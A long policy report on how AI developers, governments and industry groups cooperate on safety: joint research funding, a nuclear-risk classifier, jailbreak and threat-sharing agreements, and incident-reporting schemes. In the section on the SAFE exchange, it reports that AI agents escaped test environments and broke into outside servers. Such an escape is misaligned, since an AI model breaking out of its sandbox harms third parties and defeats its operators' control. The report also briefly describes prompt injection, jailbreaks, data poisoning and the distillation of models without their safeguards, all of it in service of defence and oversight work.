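The fund has already produced tools that developers can use. By June 2025 its grantees had completed tests of whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses or bacteria, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Every frontier developer faces the question of whether its models pose this risk, so it makes sense for rivals to pay for such tests jointly. Much of the Alignment Project's research is more speculative. It could matter more if it succeeds, but a company is less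 likely to find an immediate use for it.

### A classifier built on nuclear secrets

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. An AI company lacks the classified knowledge to judge this alone. It also can't block every question about nuclear physics, since students, doctors and power-station engineers need answers.

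NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that picks out the worrying conversations.

The two sides then had to test the classifier without NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic exposing its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts, which are questions written for the test. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases, some dangerous and some harmless. Anthropic ran the classifier on these and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.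 This worked because a weapons expert can mark an invented question as dangerous without revealing the secret that makes it dangerous.

The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

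These figures are good, but the result for harmless prompts is weaker evidence because the test seems to have included only about 80 of them. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, made no other errors and was wrong 3.8% of the time overall, then about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2). That leaves about 80 harmless prompts in a set of about 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

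Small error rates matter because the mix of real conversations is very different from the test set. Suppose users have 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics for every ten dangerous ones. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 100 harmless conversations and nine or ten dangerous ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of testing. In its account, it does not mention keeping back a separate set of prompts for a final check. If it kept none back, some of the classifier's success may come from adjustments that suit this kind of test.

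Anthropic applied the classifier to a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing that it was running. This was a fair test of whether it worked outside the original test set, but the testers were not real criminals. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-positive rate for it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) repeats the company's test results and adds no real-world figures.

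Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. That could spread the benefit well beyond Claude, although each company would still have to choose to build one.

### NIST's consortium

NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and the group started work in early 2024. It aimed to develop a science of measuring AI safety, since companies and governments had no agreed way to test whether a system was safe. NIST announced at the time that the members included companies, universities, non-profits, and state and local governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, according to Fortune (2025). Membership grew from about 200 organisations at launch to more than 290 by March 2026.

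Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outsiders. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models. Only organisations can join, and each must name every person who will take part, even informally. Foreign organisations may apply, but NIST vets all applicants.

Joining the consortium does not give a member the access to models that CAISI's testers have. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) distinguished its research agreements from its memoranda with frontier developers. The research agreements, including the consortium's, cover exchanges of tests and data. The memoranda give CAISI access to models, let it share results confidentially, and waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid it to attack a product.

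There is little public evidence of what the consortium achieved in its first two years. NIST did not publish records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members may have done useful work in private, and some of it may have informed NIST's guidance. But the consortium is meant to establish common methods, so it has to publish them at some point for people outside the group to adopt them.

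The consortium continued after the institute it was named for became CAISI in June 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later asked NIST to use the consortium for measurement science that would promote the development of AI. On 29 May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and called for new members. According to NIST, the NIST AI Consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its aims include promoting American AI technology. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

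Some of the safety work continues under the new name. One of the six task groups restarts the earlier group on chemical and biological security. Another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. The others cover evaluation methods, risk assessment, templates for documenting AI systems, and "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that NIST will pass to the private bodies that write the final ones. In July, NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August 2026, which suggests that the consortium had done little for some time.

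Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is also a partnership of universities, companies and government, but it concentrates on security. The government launched it in November 2024 with partners including Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. Its aims include turning research into commercial products. In LASR's description, universities identify new questions and businesses report the threats they meet when they build and use AI.

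### Who owns the results and who can stop publication

Joint research can help the whole field only if other people can read and use it. A company that owned the results could keep a useful safeguard from its rivals, and a funder with a veto could block the publication of an embarrassing finding.

The Alignment Project has no single set of grant terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a standard grant agreement that researchers cannot negotiate, but other funders may issue their own, according to AISI's *How to apply*. AISI's *Example of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement* advises recipients to read the version that applies to their funder. Two researchers in the same programme could therefore have different rights over their work, depending on who funds them. Businesses that apply also face additional terms.

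The application guidance encourages openness by requiring applicants to explain how they will share their findings or put them into practice, and reviewers take this into account. However, it does not state who will own the results or whether a funder may delay or block publication. A researcher who plans to criticise one of the companies behind the fund would need to check the contract on both points.

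In the nuclear project, Anthropic runs the classifier on its own service, and NNSA controls the classified information behind the indicators. In its account, Anthropic does not mention who owns the classifier or whether either side can veto a publication. Whatever the contract provides, NNSA has a partial veto in practice because it can keep classified information out of anything Anthropic publishes. NNSA has a good reason to withhold this information, since a full list of indicators could show an attacker which words to avoid, but withholding it also prevents independent researchers from fully checking whether the indicators are right.

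NIST has published the clearest restrictions on what members of its AI consortium may say in public. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs* of July 2026, members may describe the consortium publicly only with a set paragraph that NIST has written, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against those who go further. Members may repost news about the consortium on social media only if NIST published it first. Before publishing an outside piece, such as an opinion article, they must send the draft to NIST for review and clearance.

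NIST has a legitimate reason to stop companies from using membership as an advertisement, and the set paragraph includes a statement that NIST does not endorse products. A ban on false claims of endorsement would achieve that. The clearance rule also makes it hard for a member to tell the public that the consortium is wasting its time or has dropped an important subject. The FAQs do not explain whether scientific papers need the same clearance or who owns research results. Restrictions on what members can add are a serious weakness for a group that has published so little about its own work.

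### Whether the research would have happened anyway

Partnerships are most justified when they produce research that neither side could have done alone, and the nuclear classifier comes closest to this. Anthropic could have built a classifier from public books and papers, but it could not have reliably found out which questions those sources had led it to misjudge. NNSA had that knowledge but could not access Claude's traffic or install a filter on it. The project needed little new technology. According to Anthropic, the hardest part was getting a security agency and a private company to work together within their limits on sharing information.

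How much difference the Alignment Project's money makes probably varies from grant to grant. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called even the original sum a meaningful addition to the field, compared with spending by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work. The number of applications also shows that many researchers wanted more money. Economists and physicists who had never worked on alignment may not have started without a special fund, whereas an organisation like LawZero, which exists to do this kind of research, would probably have looked for money elsewhere.

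The companies could also have paid for outside research without a government. In a statement quoted by DIGIT, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, argued that independent teams need to test different assumptions and approaches, and that the company's support for the fund complements its internal work. That is a sensible reason, but the sum is very small for a company of OpenAI's size. DIGIT called the whole £27 million a rounding error beside the money going into AI development. UK AISI gave many funders a way to share the cost of finding and supporting good projects, and ensured that no single company chose the topics.

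UK AISI could learn more about the effect of its grants by finding out what happened to the teams it rejected. It turned down 41 of the 101 proposals shortlisted after the first review. If most of those teams found other funding and did the work anyway, the grants probably changed less than they appear to have, whereas if most gave up, the fund made a difference. The comparison would be imperfect because the winning proposals were presumably stronger, but it would cost little and be more informative than counting grants.

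The AI Safety Fund's biological tests would probably have existed in some form without the fund, because developers need them to assess their own models. But joint funding makes companies more likely to use the same test and get comparable results, which is also the main argument for NIST's consortium. Companies and universities already devise ways to evaluate AI, but none of them has NIST's standing to turn competing methods into a common one. So far, smaller agreements have produced more. For example, Scale AI's chemistry test, DualChem, came out of the company's own partnership with CAISI, and NIST lists Scale's research agreement separately from the consortium's.

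## How do rival AI companies share threats with one another?

AI developers have information that they want to keep out of public view, such as a jailbreak that still works or the methods of a group that keeps trying to steal a model. Rival developers could use that information to protect themselves, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed what the Forum calls a first-of-its-kind agreement to share such information.

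### The agreement of March 2025

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the agreement. The Forum had spent about a year working out the terms with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tried a simpler kind of sharing, based on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI issued reports on threats, the Forum helped notify the right researchers at the other companies.

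The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in the models themselves. Besides jailbreaks, they include data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to make it misbehave.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. For example, a company might pass on the network addresses of hackers who had tried to steal its model's weights.
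- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A developer might discover that its new model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, and warn the others to test theirs for the same ability.

The Forum deliberately limited the agreement to risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A chatbot's bad medical advice would probably fall outside that scope, even if several companies' products had the same fault. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who can fix a problem and spares them large numbers of reports they can't use.

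Companies also need to know what will happen to their information after they share it. The Forum has built legal and technical systems that it says keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. According to its May 2026 brief, recipients may not use the information to build a better product. They may use it for only nine purposes, such as strengthening their safeguards, designing safety tests, or training a model to close a known safety gap.

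Limits on how companies may use shared information are hard to enforce. News that a rival's unreleased model has become very good at hacking is a safety warning, but it also reveals the rival's progress. An engineer who reads the warning can't forget it when planning ordinary work. The Frontier Model Forum lists the permitted uses but does not explain how anyone would detect a breach.

### What the members have exchanged

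The Frontier Model Forum published its main account of the results, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, on 16 February 2026. According to it, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

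The update contains no counts or measured outcomes, such as the number of reports, how many of the six companies sent any, how quickly they sent them, or how many flaws the recipients fixed. In February the Forum wrote that the exchange had "supported" its members' efforts to improve safety. By May it was reporting "concrete" improvements across member firms, but it still gave no example.

Confidentiality only partly explains the lack of public detail about the Forum's threat sharing. The Forum couldn't publish a working jailbreak, but it could publish how many jailbreaks members had shared and how long fixes typically took. OpenAI published such details about the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent without showing attackers how to exploit them. Without similar details from the Forum, outsiders can't tell whether its members share reports regularly or only a few times a year.

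The Forum's executive director testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, confirmed that all six members were party to the agreement but gave no figures on its use. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and on when information they give to agencies might become public. He also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than build new ones. That is sensible where the existing channels work, since trust takes time to build, but Meserole runs one of them and offered little evidence of how well it works.

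Meserole also argued in his testimony that the hacking skills of recent models followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years, and that policymakers had known too little about it. For much of that time, the Forum's members had a channel for sharing news of dangerous capabilities, but it was open only to them, so officials depended on each developer's dealings with agencies such as CAISI.

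In February the Frontier Model Forum planned a pilot to share information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to share information, and Meserole did not mention a pilot in June. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's web page for the programme, lists the original agreement, the February update and the May brief, but no pilot. In September the February update was still the latest item in the Forum's list of news. There is therefore no public report that the pilot took place, although the Forum may have run it quietly.

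Some members have been working together more closely. That same month, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a Washington briefing that his company had been cooperating with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg).

The Forum has also started work on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Security teams already score software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and in November 2026 the Forum proposed a similar system for jailbreaks. It grades them by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Anthropic had already published an early draft of a severity scale when it restored public access to Claude Fable 5. It developed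 that draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected defenders access to its models to find software flaws.

A common severity scale would help a company that receives many reports decide which to deal with first. It would also help the Forum fill the gap in its own record, because the Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks at each severity level without describing any of them.

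### Why a company might hold back

Even with good safeguards, a company may do better by using what its rivals share and sharing nothing itself. For example, suppose two companies each find one new jailbreak per round, say every three months, and decide whether to share it. If a company shares, it loses 1 point, through staff time and whatever it reveals about its own model. The receiver gains 3 points because it can block the attack before anyone tries it.

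| | Company B shares | Company B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A shares** | Both gain 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| **Company A withholds** | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Neither gains |

In a single round, Company A does better by withholding, whether or not Company B shares. It gains 3 instead of 2 if B shares, and avoids a loss of 1 if B withholds. Company B faces the same choice, so both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had shared.

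Repeating the exchange can change the result. Suppose the companies expect to keep sharing indefinitely but will permanently expel anyone they catch withholding. Let *d* be the value a company puts on next round's gains compared with this round's, so that at *d* = 0.5 a gain three months from now counts half as much as the same gain today. A company that withholds saves 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. The later losses add up to 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ and so on, which equals 2*d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least 1 when *d* is at least one third, so a company does at least as well by sharing if it values next round's gains at least a third as much as this round's.

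The threshold of one third is what the sender loses by sharing divided by what the receiver gains. Halving the sender's loss would lower the threshold to one sixth. Besides serving a legal purpose, the Forum's rules on confidentiality and permitted uses lower the threshold, because a company that trusts them has less to lose by sharing.

But this calculation holds only if the others always notice when a company withholds. If they notice with probability *p* in each round, the expected loss falls to *p* times the earlier figure, and sharing is the better choice only if *d* is at least 1/(1 + 2*p*). With an even chance of being caught, next round's gains must count at least half as much as this round's. If the chance is one in ten, they must count at least five sixths as much, and if nobody ever finds out, withholding is always the better choice.

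The Forum's members are probably closer to the low end, because a jailbreak found by a company's own testers may leave no trace outside the company. Rivals might learn of it later if the company publishes its research, or if a government tester finds the same flaw in several models. Outside researchers could also expose a company that keeps their reports to itself. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes report a flaw to only one developer although it affects others. That developer may then be the only one able to warn the rest. None of these checks is reliable, and the Forum calls the agreement voluntary and has described no penalty for withholding information.

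Expulsion might not be a convincing threat either, because the remaining members would lose the expelled company's contributions. A group of six frontier developers would be much less useful without one of the largest.

In other ways the example is too pessimistic. If one company's model helped someone carry out a biological attack, the public and lawmakers would probably turn on the whole industry. A company that warns its rivals therefore also protects itself, and may lose very little by sharing. Engineers who deal with each other regularly may also share information out of professional habit, without working out what they gain each time.

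Economists studied these incentives soon after the first sector centres opened. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that sharing can let firms reach the same level of security for less money. Without further incentives, however, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' efforts, and all invest too little. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more in industries where firms' products are close substitutes.

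That second result is encouraging for AI, where customers can switch easily between similar models. But both papers are about firms that protect their own systems and profits, whereas much of the harm from a jailbroken model could fall on people who have never dealt with its developer. Suppose sending a warning loses the sender 1 point, gains its rival half a point, and saves the public 10 points. The two companies would have no commercial reason to exchange such warnings, even if each could see everything the other did. Better monitoring within the Forum wouldn't solve this, which is an argument for giving public bodies some part in the exchange.

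### The exchange about copied models

Sharing is easiest when all the companies want to stop the same thing. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help each other detect Chinese competitors that copied their models, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Distillation copies some of a strong "teacher" model's abilities into a "student" model at a much lower cost. A developer asks the teacher many questions and trains the student on the answers. Distillation has many legitimate uses, such as making a small, cheap version of a company's own model. The companies call it adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale and against their terms of service.

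Rivals have good practical reasons to cooperate against model copying. A copier can spread its questions over many accounts and several companies, so each company may see only part of the pattern. Describing a suspicious account reveals little about the model it was copying. In the example's terms, a company loses far less than 1 by sending and the benefit is large, so even companies that distrust each other should be willing to share.

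The public benefit is less obvious. Meserole told Congress that distillation threatens security in two ways. Foreign rivals can use it to speed up their own AI programmes, and hackers linked to their governments can then use the results against the United States. Distillation also copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, so if the copier releases the new model for anyone to download, criminals can use it with no company able to block them. He concluded that efforts to protect essential services such as power and water would fail unless the government also dealt with distillation.

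The argument about lost safeguards is strong for some abilities and weak for others. A freely available copy of a model that can break into company networks would endanger the public, whoever owned the original. If the copy is only good at writing advertisements or translating letters, the main losers are the American companies, and their customers may gain a cheaper alternative. Meserole's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer accused of distilling American models. Attackers have used DeepSeek's own model, but even if the accusation is true, they may not have relied on anything DeepSeek copied.

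The agreement lets members use shared information only for safety and security. The companies therefore have a reason to stress the security risks of copying, since they could not otherwise use the exchange to fight it. Distillation can be both a real threat and a commercial grievance, and the exchange probably protects both the public and the companies' property. How much it protects each depends on what the copiers are after. Outsiders could judge how much of the work served the public if the companies reported how many campaigns they had detected and how many had aimed at abilities such as hacking or biology. Meserole's testimony includes neither figure.

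### A wider exchange: SAFE

A much larger group proposed a different design. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen founding members. A week later the alliance had more than 120, including Intel, Visa and the bank Capital One, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 4 August it published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE.

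The SAFE draft followed two disclosures that showed the need for something like it. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ten days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat all helped write the draft.

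The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) argues that companies now tend to investigate such incidents internally, so other companies do not learn from them. The foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source software projects, is running the public consultation on the draft.

SAFE deals mainly with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Members would report any case where an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. A case would still have to be reported if the target was believed to be only a simulation, since under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", as quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

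After an incident, a member would have to meet several deadlines:

- It would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- It would send SAFE a first, confidential report within four business days.
- It would publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it.
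- It would report on its repairs within 90 days.

The member would also keep the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's record of its actions, and the permissions and credentials it had used. SAFE's analysts would compare reports, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. For example, if agents kept reaching real systems during tests, SAFE might advise companies to block outgoing connections by default and to stop an agent automatically whenever its permission was in doubt, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

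Anyone can comment on the SAFE draft, and the proposed members include AI developers, their business customers, independent researchers and operators of essential services. Individual reports would be confidential, so SAFE would be open mainly in its rules, its membership and the lessons it published. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control. Most SAFE reports would follow something that had already gone wrong, whereas Forum members can warn each other about a weakness before anyone has exploited it.

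In the Forum's terms, SAFE combines information sharing with incident reporting, since companies would join voluntarily but then accept fixed triggers and deadlines. The Forum warns in its brief that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. SAFE partly avoids this by asking for a first report after four business days and an account of repairs later.

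Fixed triggers also make it easier to detect when a company withholds a report. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim may discover it and can ask why SAFE never received a report. A near miss usually has no victim, so SAFE would depend on the company involved to report it voluntarily. Reports of near misses may also be the most useful. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar systems need to know about it.

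SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others in aviation send that system confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations, and its staff look for patterns. Pilots have a strong reason to take part because the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE can't offer that protection. A company's frank report could be used against it in a lawsuit, and the draft's requirement to keep detailed evidence might increase that risk. The alliance is relying instead on the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", though companies don't have to give anything up to support a draft.

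In September 2026, SAFE was still a proposal rather than a working exchange. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments. The Linux Foundation took over governance of the whole alliance that month, which should make the alliance less dependent on Nvidia.

Two of the Forum's members, Microsoft and Amazon, have contributed software to the alliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the draft came out. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the agents that caused the July incidents, and without them, SAFE would lack the internal records that best explain why an agent misbehaved. Victims that are members, such as Hugging Face, could still share their logs, but these record what an agent did on the victim's servers and contain little about the agent's instructions or safeguards.

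## What do government threat-sharing centres for AI do?

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can use its exchange, and under the SAFE draft, government agencies could only observe. A government-run centre could add what agencies know about foreign spies and about attacks on other industries. The United States has had one such channel for AI since January 2025, run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The White House called for a second in July 2025, but there is no public sign that it has opened.

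### How a report moves through CISA

CISA exchanges information with companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership that also includes other agencies and foreign governments. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for reporting flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, which its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) summarises.

Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads an invoice that contains hidden instructions, and sends customer records to a stranger. The bank can report this by email or through an encrypted web form. CISA's checklist asks for details such as:

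- what happened, whether the bank saw it directly or heard about it from someone else, and how confident it is
- the traces the attacker left, such as network addresses and the times they were active
- the model's name, version and developer, and the outside systems it could reach
- the prompt that caused the trouble and the model's response
- who was harmed, what the bank has done about it, and who the attacker may be.

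CISA accepts incomplete reports. The prompt used in an attack may be the most useful item in a report, because other companies can try it on their own systems. The attacker's network address helps them only until the attacker moves to a new one.

The sender also marks how far the report may travel, using the Traffic Light Protocol. Security teams around the world use this set of labels:

| Label | Who may see the information |
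|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention, and ignoring one carries no legal penalty, so a sender has to trust the recipients. If the bank marks its report red, CISA can't warn other banks until the bank agrees to a wider label. A green label lets the warning spread but makes a leak more likely.

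CISA's staff then sort the report by urgency, check it, compare it with other reports and add what they know from elsewhere. They remove the sender's identity before passing anything on. Depending on the label, they may share the result with companies, federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. CISA may also tell other victims that they have been attacked, publish ways to detect the attack, or work with others to disrupt the attacker's servers. The 2015 sharing act protects companies that send this information, but only if the information fits the act's definitions.

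The playbook excludes "AI safety topics", by which CISA means risks to life, health, property or the environment, and leaves companies to handle them through their own procedures. A developer whose model had started giving useful advice on making a pathogen would therefore need to report it through another channel. The playbook is voluntary for both CISA and the companies, so a company that sends a report may not get an answer.

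JCDC had problems before it took on AI. In June 2024, an advisory committee called for changes after unnamed participants complained to Politico about mismanagement, slow responses to tips and too few technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

A company that doesn't want to go to CISA can report incidents to MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government. MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with more than a dozen companies. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and trusted contributors receive anonymised data about incidents elsewhere. MITRE considers organisations for membership when they submit a report, which gives them a reason to contribute. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems.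 In its checklist, CISA asks companies to refer to ATLAS where they can, so that victims of the same attack describe it in the same terms.

### The AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. It gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, together with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The AI-ISAC would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses in every sector.

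That month, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo with several options was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no launch date. Officials were trying not to duplicate the work of private groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later feel the need to build a parallel group.

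The centre does not appear to have launched. In March 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described it as part of the administration's plans. The administration has since started other bodies that could do some of the same work, including Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that President Trump announced the task force in October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Neither Gold Eagle nor the task force is a membership body through which companies could regularly exchange threat intelligence.

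Another organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC, so a company looking for the government centre in the Action Plan could easily contact the wrong one. The International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private group that supports information-sharing organisations, hosts the existing AI-ISAC at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. AI-ISAC's launch notice, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), promises a "globally trusted platform" for threat intelligence, but names no member companies and mentions no government mandate. The two speakers at its launch webinar were former Homeland Security officials. The organisation had been using the name for more than three months when Andersen talked about avoiding a parallel group.

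### Whether AI needs its own centre

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own sector centre, opposes creating a separate one for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing or custom-made malware. The sector centres understand their members' systems and already exchange information with each other through a national council. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI threats.

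The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and officials' attention. But its argument is a good one when criminals use AI to carry out attacks. A hospital has to block a convincing fake email whether a person or a model wrote it, and the health sector's centre already knows whom to warn.

The argument is weaker when the first evidence of a threat is in an AI developer's records. CNAS gives the example of a cyberattack in which an AI system did most of the work and people only supervised. Anthropic discovered it by monitoring the use of its models. The victims could see that someone was breaking in, but they could not see the conversations in which the attackers directed the model. Sector centres were built around victims' reports, so they would need a dependable link to developers to learn about such an attack early.

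Biological and other weapons raise a harder problem, because much of the relevant intelligence is secret. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) proposed an "AI threat fusion center" to deal with it. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. The name recalls the fusion centres that American states and cities set up after the September 2001 attacks, where officials from different agencies share information.

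Hersman starts with the June 2026 dispute in which the government restricted Anthropic's models over a jailbreak. She calls it a "pickup game" because officials and the company had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went. She expects the next crisis to be worse if it involves biology. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders have had practice and have channels for unclassified warnings. Biological attacks are rare, no comparable channel exists between government and the AI industry, and what agencies know about people seeking such weapons is highly classified. She argues that the two sides must build trust before a crisis because they can't build it during one.

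Hersman cites two organisations that have reached similar conclusions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share national security intelligence with frontier developers. These proposals address a gap, since CISA's playbook leaves out biological dangers and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange covers them only among companies. Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows that an agency can turn secret information into something a company can use.

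CISA's own experience of sharing classified information is less encouraging. In 2023 it sent 2,315 classified items to a small number of infrastructure companies. In 2024 it sent none, because it had decided that the technology and staff cost more than the results justified, according to the DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people in private companies held active security clearances that year, so a shortage of clearances was not the reason. The items CISA had shared were technical details of attacks, which often go out of date quickly. A fusion centre might do better, because a briefing on which step a weapons programme is struggling with could stay useful for years. It would still need people who can judge which secrets a developer could act on.

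### The NSA and foreign spies

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to work with industry on threats to AI systems. If a foreign service is trying to steal an AI company's model weights or recruit one of its engineers, the NSA may learn of it before the company does.

On 8 December 2026 the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The statement, as reported, named no companies and gave no example of an attack that the NSA had helped to stop. The government's public work includes a September 2026 advisory, which Lotz links to, on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. A public advisory gives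 every developer the same warning, but the government has to leave out anything it doesn't want the distillers to read.

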